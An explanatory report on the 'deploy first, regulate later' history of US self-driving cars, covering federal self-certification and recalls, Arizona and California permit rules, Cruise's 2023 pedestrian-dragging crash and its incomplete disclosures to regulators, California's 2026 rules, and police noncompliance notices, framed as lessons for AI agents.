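# Deploying autonomous systems first and regulating them later: the record of self-driving cars and what it implies for AI agents

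## What does it mean to deploy first and regulate later, and why was it legal?

In self-driving cars, software does some or all of the driving. Since the mid-2010s, carmakers have sold cars that steer and brake under a driver's supervision. By 2025, robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver, were running in cities in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. Both kinds of car reached public roads before the United States had rules on how such software must drive, who is responsible for its errors or what its maker must disclose.

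Deploying first and regulating later means releasing a technology as existing law allows, then writing specific rules once experience or an accident shows a need for them. This leaves deferred problems, which are known questions of safety, liability or disclosure that had no binding answer at release. Developers are now releasing AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools, accounts or computers with little human direction) in much the same way, so the record of self-driving cars is relevant to them too.

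### Who is driving

Engineers and regulators sort these systems from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale maintained by SAE International, an engineering society. Most of the examples here come from the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025).

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Warns, or brakes for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
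| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives, with help | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and remains the driver | Tesla's Autopilot |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Takes over on request | "Traffic jam chauffeur" |
| 4 | Drives within set operating conditions | Nothing | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing | None on the market |

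The most important legal distinction is between Level 2 and Level 4. SAE (2022) says the person behind the wheel of a Level 2 car is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". A Level 4 car may have nobody who could count as the driver.

In November 2015, Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, how to certify a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal rules defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. NHTSA (2016) replied that the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which in Google's car was the self-driving system. The agency confined this reading to Google's design and to the federal equipment standards, so the letter did not settle who pays after a crash. But it shows how Level 4 changes the driver from a licensed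 person, whom the states regulate, into a part of the car's equipment, which the federal government regulates.

### Why nobody had to approve the software

States license drivers, make and enforce traffic law, and set the rules on insurance and liability. The federal government regulates the vehicle, and federal law limits the safety standards that states may impose on it (pre-emption). Driving software is hard to classify because it is part of the vehicle but does the driver's job. It could reach a buyer without state or federal approval through the following steps.

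1. Congress gave NHTSA power to set safety standards for new vehicles. It did not give the agency the job of approving vehicles before sale.
2. The maker declares that its own vehicle meets every standard in force on the date of manufacture. This is self-certification. NHTSA checks afterwards, by buying cars from dealers and testing them, as it explains in NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.
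3. The standards covered such things as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. Their drafters assumed a human driver, and no standard contained a test of how well software drives.
4. A car of conventional design could therefore gain new driving software and still meet the standards. The government acknowledged in NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) that "no specific federal legal barrier" stood in the way of selling even a highly automated one.
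5. State law contained no general ban.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith reviewed international, national and state rules and found no law that categorically prohibited automated driving, contradicting a *New York Times* op-ed that had declared driverless cars illegal in all 50 states. The "probably" in the title of his paper, *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2013), was deliberate. New York required a driver to keep one hand on the wheel, the District of Columbia required a driver's full attention, and the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which binds the states as federal law, requires every vehicle to have a driver able to control it. Smith thought a car that drove as safely and lawfully as a human would count as under control, but he presented this as a prediction of how officials and courts would read the treaty.

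Removing the human's controls, however, conflicted with federal rules. The brake standard called for a foot control, and NHTSA told Google that it could not interpret the standard to allow a car without one, so the company would need an exemption or a new rule. Exemptions cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year for each maker, and by July 2025 the agency had granted one under that programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most Level 4 cars avoid the problem by keeping their steering wheels and pedals. Federal rules thus required permission to remove a brake pedal without requiring approval of how well the software braked.

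### What the regulator can do afterwards

The federal government regulates car safety mainly after sale, through recalls, which legally require the manufacturer to remedy a safety defect. NHTSA can pursue a defect that creates an unreasonable risk even where no standard applies, so its authority has always covered software defects.

NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes the stages of a formal case. It normally opens with a preliminary evaluation, in which investigators demand technical information from the manufacturer and look for signs of an unreasonable risk. If they need more, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, which includes inspections, tests and sometimes questions to competing manufacturers. If the evidence holds up and the manufacturer still does not act, NHTSA can request a recall and then order one, and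 the Justice Department can sue to enforce the order. Few cases go that far. In 2019 the agency oversaw 966 recalls and needed only 88 formal investigations, because manufacturers often agreed to recalls after discussions with the agency.

A maker must file a defect report within five working days after it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect. It must then notify owners within 60 days and pay for the remedy, which for software is usually an over-the-air update. NHTSA can follow up with a recall query, which examines whether the remedy worked or whether owners received proper notice, or an audit query, which examines whether a company has submitted the safety data it owes the agency.

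Tesla's Autopilot went through nearly all of this process while about two million cars stayed on the road. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency upgraded a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis in June 2022, and Tesla filed a recall in December 2023. In April 2024 the agency closed the analysis and opened a recall query into the remedy.

That pace was not unusual. Federal auditors sampled 35 NHTSA investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 had missed their deadlines, Motor1 reported in 2023. The internal targets were then 120 days for a preliminary evaluation and a year for the full analysis, and NHTSA's website now gives eight months and 18 months. NHTSA needs to investigate quickly because it relies on correcting problems after the fact.

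### The decision to wait

Legal silence let companies start. Governments then had several chances to end it.

Nevada passed the first law on driverless cars in 2011, at Google's request, according to the Las Vegas Sun. The statute told the state's motor vehicle department to write safety and performance standards and to designate areas for testing. Calo (2011), in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, remarked that he knew of no law that had prohibited driverless cars. Florida and California soon followed, and California later built a permit system. Smith pointed out that these states had mostly regulated automated cars, not legalised them as newspapers reported. Nevada now required special registration of the car and its operator, while Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, did not.

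In 2015 Smith told a reporter that specific legal frameworks made the rules "more onerous", and that this had helped to persuade other states they could do without legislation. Stanford CIS excerpted the article as *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*.

Arizona made its lack of rules a policy. In an executive order of August 2015, Governor Doug Ducey instructed state agencies to support testing on public roads, but required a licensed person to monitor and operate the car, according to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. When Uber moved its test cars to the state in December 2016, officials advertised the lack of special permits as one of Arizona's attractions (Arizona Department of Transportation, *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona*, 2016). In March 2018, one of those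 cars struck and killed a woman crossing a street in Tempe. Earlier that month, Ducey had signed a second order, which required the cars to obey traffic law and reach a safe condition after a failure. The legislature put much of the second order into law in 2021, six years after the first order (date from the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*).

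The Department of Transportation explicitly chose to issue its 2016 policy as guidance so that it could act faster. Compliance was voluntary, and the department asked states not to turn the text into law, but it said binding rules might follow. NHTSA had already told Google that rulemaking could be too slow as a first response to a fast-changing technology. In 2017 a new administration replaced the policy with a lighter one that it did not intend to enforce, though recalls still applied, as F&I Magazine's *Trump Administration Streamlines Self-Driving Guidelines* (2017) reported. The administration invited companies to publish safety self-assessments. By mid-2025, 33 companies had written one, and 27 of those were public. Bills that would have gone further did not pass Congress.

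### Was waiting reasonable?

The best-known account of this predicament is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing that it will do harm and being able to change it. People lack that knowledge early on, and by the time they have it, other technologies have come to depend on the first one and control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge gave the example of the car, whose design was easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could foresee leaded petrol or smog. Decades later, the damage was obvious but very hard to undo. Collingridge put little faith in better forecasts and recommended making decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to reverse.

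Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that foresight comes in degrees. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. He added that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some prediction of how bad the mistakes will be.

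Automated cars look much more like Croy's electric car than like Collingridge's car of 1908. Smith raised the deferred problems in 2013, years before robotaxis were in regular service. He asked how laws that demand "reasonable" or "prudent" driving would apply to a designer's decisions, what sort of "unreasonable risk" in software would trigger a recall, and how manufacturers, owners, operators and passengers would divide responsibility for a crash. Nobody could know then how often the cars would fail, or how. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore a decent excuse for not setting a numerical safety threshold in 2013, but a poor one for leaving liability and disclosure open, since neither question depended on the failure rate.

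Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, defended delaying regulation as a matter of principle in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies without asking permission, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show serious harm. He reasoned that societies learn by trial and error, that rules written to prevent the worst outcomes also block the best ones, and that courts and regulators can deal with harms as they appear. The argument suits road traffic well because human driving is already so deadly. In 2015, 35,092 people died on American roads, and if software drives better than people, each year of delay means more deaths.

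However, that condition was unproven at launch, and the trial exposed pedestrians who had not agreed to take part. Thierer's argument also depends on timely remedies, which are hard to assume given NHTSA's missed deadlines.

Two law professors, Pollman and Barry (2017), give a less flattering explanation in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*. For some companies, they argue, changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. These companies work in legal grey areas, try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond, and mobilise their users once regulators act. Uber is the main example in the article's 2016 draft. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on Uber's growth in 2015, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait and led to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan.

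Pollman and Barry's description fits automated driving only loosely. Their article includes Tesla because it fought laws that stopped carmakers from selling directly to customers, not because of Autopilot. In Nevada, Google faced no ban and asked the legislature for a statute. But their account of growth does apply to automated driving. Once millions of people own a feature, or a city's residents ride in robotaxis every day, a rule that would take the service away will face opposition from its users. Collingridge thought of entrenchment as something that happens to a technology, while Pollman and Barry show companies deliberately pursuing it. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) is more favorable to such companies, arguing that they create overlooked openings for democratic feedback. That may be so, but the public can only give useful feedback on what it knows, and disclosure was one of the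 things put off.

### Three verdicts

A deferred problem is *solved* if a binding duty now exists and there is evidence that conduct changed. It is *partly solved* if the duty exists but has a large gap or there is no such evidence. It *became normal practice* if companies carried on as before until the people writing later rules took the practice for granted.

Traffic law forbids drivers to pass a stopped school bus that is showing its red lights. After Waymo's driverless cars passed some, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, and in December 2025 Waymo filed a recall for a software update that it had finished installing on 17 November. The correction met Collingridge's standard in being cheap and complete within weeks, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its evaluation came after the update. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a recall query to find out why.

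The problem is partly solved. The duty is binding and the regulator is enforcing it, but there is no evidence that conduct has changed. Nearly a year of driving followed the update, and the case record gives no mileage, so the rate of illegal passes may have fallen. If a later fix was shown to stop them, the problem would count as solved. If regulators instead accepted some number of passed buses as a normal part of running a fleet, and wrote their next rules around that number, it would have become normal practice.

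## How did California license robotaxis, and why did Cruise lose its permit?

California was among the first states to write specific rules for automated cars. In 2012 its legislature allowed companies to test them on public roads with a driver on board, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then built a permit system. The DMV published rules for testing with a driver in 2014, and its rules for cars without a driver took effect on 2 April 2018, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing.

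The DMV decides whether a robotaxi may drive, but the company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers and charge them. The CPUC regulates businesses that carry passengers for money, and its *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) describes the programmes under which it grants robotaxi companies this permission.

| Permit | Since | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
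| DMV, testing with a driver | 2014 | Test drives with a trained driver at the wheel |
| DMV, driverless testing | 2018 | Test drives with nobody at the wheel |
| DMV, deployment | 2018 | Public service beyond testing |
| CPUC, pilot | 2018 | Passenger rides, but no fares and no sharing between strangers |
| CPUC, deployment | 2020 | Paid and shared rides, with or without a safety driver |

### What an applicant had to show

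To test without a driver under the 2018 rules, a company needed industry-standard protection against cyber-attacks, a communication link between the car and a remote operator, and a plan for how police should deal with the car. It also had to state the roads, speeds, weather and areas for which it had designed the system. To deploy, it had to certify that its cars could obey the rules of the road. For paid driverless rides, the CPUC then required a DMV deployment permit and a Passenger Safety Plan covering how riders would find the right car, reach the company's staff during a trip and get help if somebody threatened them.

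Very few of these requirements measured how well the car drove. The rules relied on the company to certify that itself, much as federal law relies on self-certification.

The rules had other gaps. Companies did not have to complete a set number of miles at one stage before moving to the next. They had to report crashes to the DMV for cars on testing permits but not for deployed cars, although in practice they kept reporting those too, and a federal order required similar reports. If a company broke the rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke its permit.

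The DMV's power to withdraw permits had worked well enough on a small scale. In October 2021, a test car belonging to the start-up Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign seconds after its software shut itself down. The DMV withdrew the company's permit, and when it let Pony.ai back on the road late the next year, it required a safety driver. The related federal recall covered only three vehicles, and withdrawing a permit is a much harder decision when thousands of people ride in a company's cars.

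Still, California has settled the most basic question that had been put off. A company must now get a permit before it sends a driverless car into traffic, and companies do wait for their permits. As many as 58 companies at a time have held permits to test with a driver. By June 2026, only six had ever received a permit to test without a driver, and three had received one to deploy without a driver.

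### San Francisco objects

Cruise, a San Francisco company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), was one of those three. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) let it charge for driverless rides on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In December 2022 Cruise asked to extend the paid service to the whole city at all hours.

San Francisco's transport agencies and its Mayor's Office of Disability protested. From late May to the end of 2022, 911 callers had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. The cars had blocked buses and light rail, obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency and run over a fire hose. The city asked the CPUC to keep Cruise out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, to let the fleet grow only in fixed steps, and to publish data on the cars' readiness at least 30 days before any expansion.

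CPUC staff decided that this was not a proper protest, because it reopened an earlier decision and rested on policy objections. The commission discussed the arguments anyway and rejected them. It reasoned that the DMV had authority over driving safety and had already approved Cruise's operating conditions, so the CPUC would not change those conditions or cap the fleet. The CPUC's own 2020 decision had set no performance thresholds. The CPUC therefore deferred to the DMV on driving safety, and the DMV's rules had relied heavily on the company's certificate.

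The two sides were more evenly matched on the evidence. San Francisco calculated that Cruise's cars had injury collisions much more often than average human drivers. The CPUC reasonably answered that six months and roughly 790,000 miles made a very small sample, and that the city had not properly considered who was responsible for each crash. But the commission also dismissed the city's list of incidents as "anecdotes," even though no rule required companies to report unplanned stops and the public could see only redacted versions of Cruise's quarterly data because the company had claimed confidentiality. The city had counted 911 calls because it had little other data. The CPUC had begun work on better reporting in May 2023, and San Francisco wanted it to finish that work before deciding.

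The CPUC also received 39 favourable responses to Cruise's application, several from organisations of blind and disabled people who expected the service to help them get around. Cruise had reported five collisions under its paid driverless permit, none with injuries.

On 10 August 2023 the commissioners approved Cruise's expansion and Waymo's, each by three votes to one. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted no, wanted to wait until November and first learn how the companies would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. Mission Local (2023) reported that John Reynolds, who voted yes, had been Cruise's lawyer from 2019 to 2021 and did not recuse himself.

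The vote had less effect on the streets than the coverage suggested. Cruise and Waymo could already give free driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, as the CPUC noted when it announced the result. A refusal would have limited the companies' income and probably slowed their growth, but it would not have taken their cars off the road.

Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV did not want to shut the service down but had no milder option under its rules, so it negotiated with Cruise, which agreed to halve its fleet. The cut was quick and probably sensible, but it depended on the company's consent.

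### The collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a person driving a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before its final stop, according to the California DMV's suspension order (2023).

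Cruise said its software had classified the collision as a side impact. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), the car had also failed to detect that someone was underneath it. Pulling out of the traffic lane is a reasonable response to a minor scrape, and San Francisco had complained for months about driverless cars that stayed put. But with a person underneath, the car should have stayed where it was.

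Cruise did not cause the first impact, and its statements about the second did the company more damage than the impact itself. The day after the crash, its staff briefed several agencies, with very different results.

| Audience | What Cruise first conveyed | When it had the full video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA | A spoken summary without the dragging, and a video that failed to play the dragging | Later on 3 October |
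| DMV | A video that ended at the first stop, according to the DMV | 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call describing an immediate stop | 19 October |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, according to Cruise employees | 3 October |
| Reporters | A clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman | Cruise never showed it to them |

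The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. The CPUC's dates come from its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), which ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished. Cruise employees said the CPUC had declined an offer to see the full video.

### How Cruise explained its silence

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the CPUC. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the 3 October meetings, including some who briefed officials. Cruise's staff planned to play the whole video and let it "speak for itself". They expected officials to ask questions, and did not raise the dragging themselves.

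The lawyers concluded that in three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. They also described Cruise's leaders as "fixated" on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision. The sharpest factual dispute was over whether the DMV saw a shortened video or a broken transmission of the full one. The lawyers thought Cruise had played or tried to play the full version, but a forensic review was inconclusive, and they had not interviewed any regulators.

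Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, criticized the law firm's report on the crash. The report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but revealed nothing of GM's, even though Cruise had mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA only "at the urging of GM". GM was also the law firm's client. In an attached engineering analysis, even the number of camera views the car could capture was blacked out. Smith thought the deception of the public was the worst part. Cruise decided not to correct its first statement to reporters, and its head of communications thought it owed journalists no information.

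The connection problems cannot explain the whole episode. The call to the CPUC involved no video. Cruise also sent NHTSA written reports on 3 and 11 October that omitted the dragging, and did not describe it in a written crash report until 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. But NHTSA had the full video within hours, so Cruise probably did not plan to hide the dragging from every regulator. Most likely, Cruise's staff wanted officials to have the evidence without having to point it out themselves.

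### The suspension and the penalties

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave as grounds that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver. Its CPUC authority to run driverless passenger service lapsed automatically because it depends on the DMV permit.

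Cruise lost its permits because of what its car did and because its staff left out information. The omission also delayed the DMV, which waited ten days for the full video and suspended the permits eleven days after receiving it. Until then, Cruise could keep carrying passengers in cars with the same fault.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits indefinitely, though later accounts often say it revoked them. It told Cruise how to apply to get them back, but the company never regained them. Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise had grounded its driverless cars everywhere within days. A month after the crash, it recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Newsday.

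A CPUC judge accepted a settlement with Cruise on 20 June 2024 (CPUC, 2024). Cruise paid a fine of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information, and agreed to send the CPUC reports of its collisions in California. Claims Journal (2024) described the sum as the maximum allowed. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and Fortune (2024) had put the possible fine at $1.5 million. That larger figure matches 15 days at $100,000, the top rate for public utilities. But the statute applies that rate only where no other penalty exists, and charter carriers such as Cruise have their own cap of $7,500. San Francisco's transport agency had asked for an independent investigation, but according to SFist (2024), the CPUC declined and relied on the report that Cruise had paid for.

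In a consent order with NHTSA signed on 26 September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for the two incomplete reports and to accept two years of closer supervision, with regular reports on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had given NHTSA a false record to influence the investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years if the company complied with their terms.

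The three fines add up to $2,112,500, about a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman, according to SFist. The suspension was a far heavier penalty because it ended Cruise's driverless business in its home city. On 10 December 2024, eleven weeks into the federal supervision, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM cited the time and resources needed, so the crash doesn't fully explain the decision, but by then Cruise had gone more than 13 months without a driverless permit in California.

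The problem of getting robotaxi companies to be candid after a crash is only partly solved. Regulators punished Cruise for giving an incomplete account, and a rival would be reckless to ignore that. But Cruise left the business before anyone could see whether its reporting had improved, and it is hard to tell from one case whether other companies have become more forthcoming.

### The rules of April 2026

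The California DMV published draft rules in August 2024 and adopted the final ones on 28 April 2026, nearly 31 months after the collision. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes them as the most comprehensive in the country. The final rules address each gap in the 2018 rules.

A company must now test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to deploy. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles at each testing stage. For low-speed vehicles, the requirement is 10,000 miles a stage, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Self-driving heavy trucks, which California previously kept off its roads, are now eligible too, but must cover 500,000 miles a stage.

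The mileage requirement for light vehicles is easy to meet. The new threshold is 50,000 miles, about a sixteenth of the 790,000 miles that the CPUC had considered too few to judge Cruise's injury rate, and Cruise would easily have met it. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, an average of roughly 61,000 a day, so its fleet covers the required distance in less than a day. Driving 50,000 miles can expose software that is clearly unready, but it provides almost no evidence about rare and serious crashes.

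The safety case matters more. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each applicant must submit a "comprehensive description" of its safety case, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. This improves on a bare certificate because an official can ask what supports each claim. But the DMV's announcement gives no maximum crash rate, so the requirement's value will depend on how rigorously reviewers question the evidence. The requirement therefore only partly solves the problem of proving safety before release. Because it is new, it will take several contested applications to show whether the DMV will reject any.

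The DMV can also restrict a company's operations without suspending its permit. It can cut the fleet, shrink its area, shorten its hours, limit its speed, keep it off the road in bad weather or require a human in the car again. The company can ask for relief once it submits data showing that it has fixed the problem. These powers would have let the DMV order the fleet cut that it had to negotiate with Cruise in August 2023. The DMV used to have no sanction short of suspension, and the new powers at least partly solve that problem. They are binding, but calling the problem fully solved would require evidence that companies change their conduct when the DMV uses them. The new rules also set duties at emergency scenes and let police send companies notices of traffic violations.

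Finally, companies with any type of permit must report crashes to the DMV in the federal format, even if the federal government drops its own reporting requirement.

### Why disengagement counts misled

For years the best-known figures on automated driving in California were disengagement counts. A disengagement occurred when the system detected a failure and switched off, or when the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Companies reported their disengagements and test mileage every year, which made it easy to rank them by disengagements per mile. The 2026 rules rightly abolish these reports.

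The number of disengagements depended on drivers' judgement. A company that told its drivers to step in at the first doubt would report more of them than one that told its drivers to wait, even though the cautious company was running the safer test. Ranking companies publicly by this count therefore rewards those that tell drivers to wait. The count also didn't account for where the cars drove, so a company testing on quiet suburban roads could score better than one testing superior software in downtown San Francisco. Every disengagement counted the same, whether the driver had prevented a collision or merely disliked the car's choice of lane.

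The requirement to report disengagements applied only to cars on testing permits, so the data stopped when a company began to carry the public without a driver. A disengagement also happens only if a person or some part of the system detects that something is wrong. On 2 October 2023 the Cruise car moved off because it had not detected the woman underneath it, so even a complete record of disengagements could have missed the most serious failure in Cruise's history.

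The replacement reports stay closer to observable events:

- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car has stopped in a live traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. The report covers how long it stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether other cars in the fleet failed at the same time.
- **Hard braking.** The car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed. Companies report this only during testing, and only on roads with limits of 35 mph or more.
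- **System failures.** A test driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the system from driving reliably.
- **Miles travelled.** Companies report this for deployed cars too, which gives regulators a denominator for the other figures.

Immobilisation reports would have supplied much of the information San Francisco asked for in early 2023, when it had to rely on 911 calls. Before the change, the DMV learned about stranded cars from social media and the news. The braking reports are less useful because they leave out city streets with a 25 mph limit, where pedestrians are most common, and they end at deployment. They could still help explain why rear-end collisions were so common, since a car that brakes without good reason is more likely to be hit from behind. These collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to a study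 cited in the Assembly's overview.

The problem of getting useful performance data has also been partly solved. The new reporting requirement covers better measures, but the DMV is phasing the rules in, and there is no record yet of what the reports have changed.

### A human driver keeps Tesla outside the system

All these permits apply to autonomous vehicles, a term the 2012 statute defines to exclude cars whose driver-assistance features cannot drive without a human's active control or monitoring. A Level 2 system needs that monitoring, so the driver needs only an ordinary driving licence and the DMV's permits don't cover the software, however much of the steering it does.

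Which cars need a permit is open to argument. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving test cars on San Francisco's streets without a permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person was monitoring them. The DMV rejected the argument and revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona. Uber was developing cars that would eventually need no driver, whereas Tesla describes the version it sells as one that a human must supervise.

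A company can run a ride service on the same basis. In March 2025 the CPUC gave Tesla a charter-party carrier permit, the ordinary licence for businesses that carry passengers in cars with human drivers. That summer Tesla began offering rides in the San Francisco Bay Area with a person in the driver's seat supervising Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its Level 2 system. Tesla also had a DMV permit to test automated cars with a driver, but that permit does not allow charging the public for automated rides. In June 2026 the Assembly's overview listed Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit. Without one, Tesla could not lawfully charge for a ride in a car with nobody at the wheel.

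There is a reasonable case for treating the two services differently. A licensed human can correct the software's mistakes and is responsible for them under traffic law, and requiring a permit for every car that can steer itself in a lane would cover a large share of new vehicles. But this case depends on how well people supervise. A passenger in a supervised Tesla relies on both the software and the supervisor's attention, and California's automated-vehicle rules don't require testing of either. Unlike a company whose software is good enough to drive alone, the operator of a supervised service doesn't need 50,000 miles of testing or a safety case, and doesn't have to report software failures to the DMV.

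Paid ride services now commonly use Level 2 software. The DMV spent 20 months revising its rules, and Tesla's service was running for the last nine of them. The DMV kept the distinction between cars that drive themselves and cars that a person is expected to supervise.

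## Who can stop a driverless car that breaks traffic law or blocks a fire engine?

The DMV can take a robotaxi company off the road by withdrawing its permit. But for years, a police officer who saw a single driverless car make an illegal turn, or a fire crew that found one blocking its route, could do little more than phone the company.

### Tickets

Police can ticket a driver who breaks traffic law. The driver pays a fine and, after enough violations, loses their licence. A driverless car has no driver to ticket, and its company has no driving licence to suspend. California's permit rules gave police no way to cite a driverless car. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* described this as a long-standing exemption for the cars.

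The exemption came from how California had written its law, and other places had no such exemption. In Austin, Texas, for example, the school district issued many $300 tickets after Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

In 2024 California's legislature passed AB 1777, which created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Police have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026, although the California Assembly's overview gives the starting date as 1 January. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure.

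1. An officer sees an apparent violation of state or local traffic law, and may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company's address. The notice gives the alleged violation, the number plate, the time and the place, and confirms that the car was driving itself.
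3. The company forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The limit is 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving put people at risk of injury.
4. The DMV may ask the company for video of the stop and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.
5. The DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if it fails to forward a notice. According to KTVU, the department can also do so for repeated or severe violations.

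In some ways this is better than a ticket. All of a company's cars run much the same software, so one illegal turn may reveal a fault in thousands of them. The DMV can also get far more data about the turn than a traffic court usually has about a human driver's mistake.

But the law sets no penalty for a notice, and the Assembly's overview found it unclear what the DMV would do after receiving one. Police also have no duty to send the DMV a copy, and the overview found no clear way for officers to check that the company had forwarded the original. The DMV therefore relies on the company to report its own violations, and might never find out if the company broke the rules by withholding a notice.

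Requiring police to send the DMV a copy of each notice would matter more than adding a fine, and it would cost almost nothing. Waymo knew of 12 citations for passing school buses in the autumn of 2025, which would come to $3,600 at Austin's rate. No robotaxi company would rewrite its software to save that much. It might do so to keep its permit, but the DMV can act on a pattern of violations only if it receives the notices. Cruise was slow to tell regulators about the dragging in 2023, which is a good reason not to depend on a company to report bad news about itself.

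The ticket problem is partly solved. California first allowed cars with no driver in April 2018, and its police got a formal way to report the cars' violations just over eight years later. Companies are now legally required to forward the police notices to the DMV, but checking whether they comply would require comparing the DMV's files with police records.

### Emergency scenes

San Francisco's count of 911 calls about stalled driverless cars starts in late May 2022. In January 2023 the city's transport authority cited such calls when it asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) not to let Waymo run a citywide commercial service. The cars had blocked traffic for anywhere from a few minutes to hours. The authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most came late at night, when few people were out to notice a stranded car.

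It also pointed out that the reports clustered downtown, on bus and cycle routes, and on the 12% of streets where more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes happen. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the clusters may partly reflect where the companies sent their cars and where people were around to see them. The software also wasn't at fault in every stoppage. In 2023 activists deliberately immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

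On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals in San Francisco. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the Assembly's overview. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company clear the streets.

Human drivers also handle traffic lights that have lost power badly, but they make different mistakes at different junctions. A fleet that runs the same software can fail in the same way across a city at once, when the emergency services are busiest. Waymo has since updated its cars to cope better with dark signals, which should help in the next power cut, but the next mass stoppage may well have another cause.

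When the blackout happened, the legislature had already passed a remedy for the unanswered calls. AB 1777 required a dedicated emergency phone line, but this requirement did not take effect until 1 July 2026.

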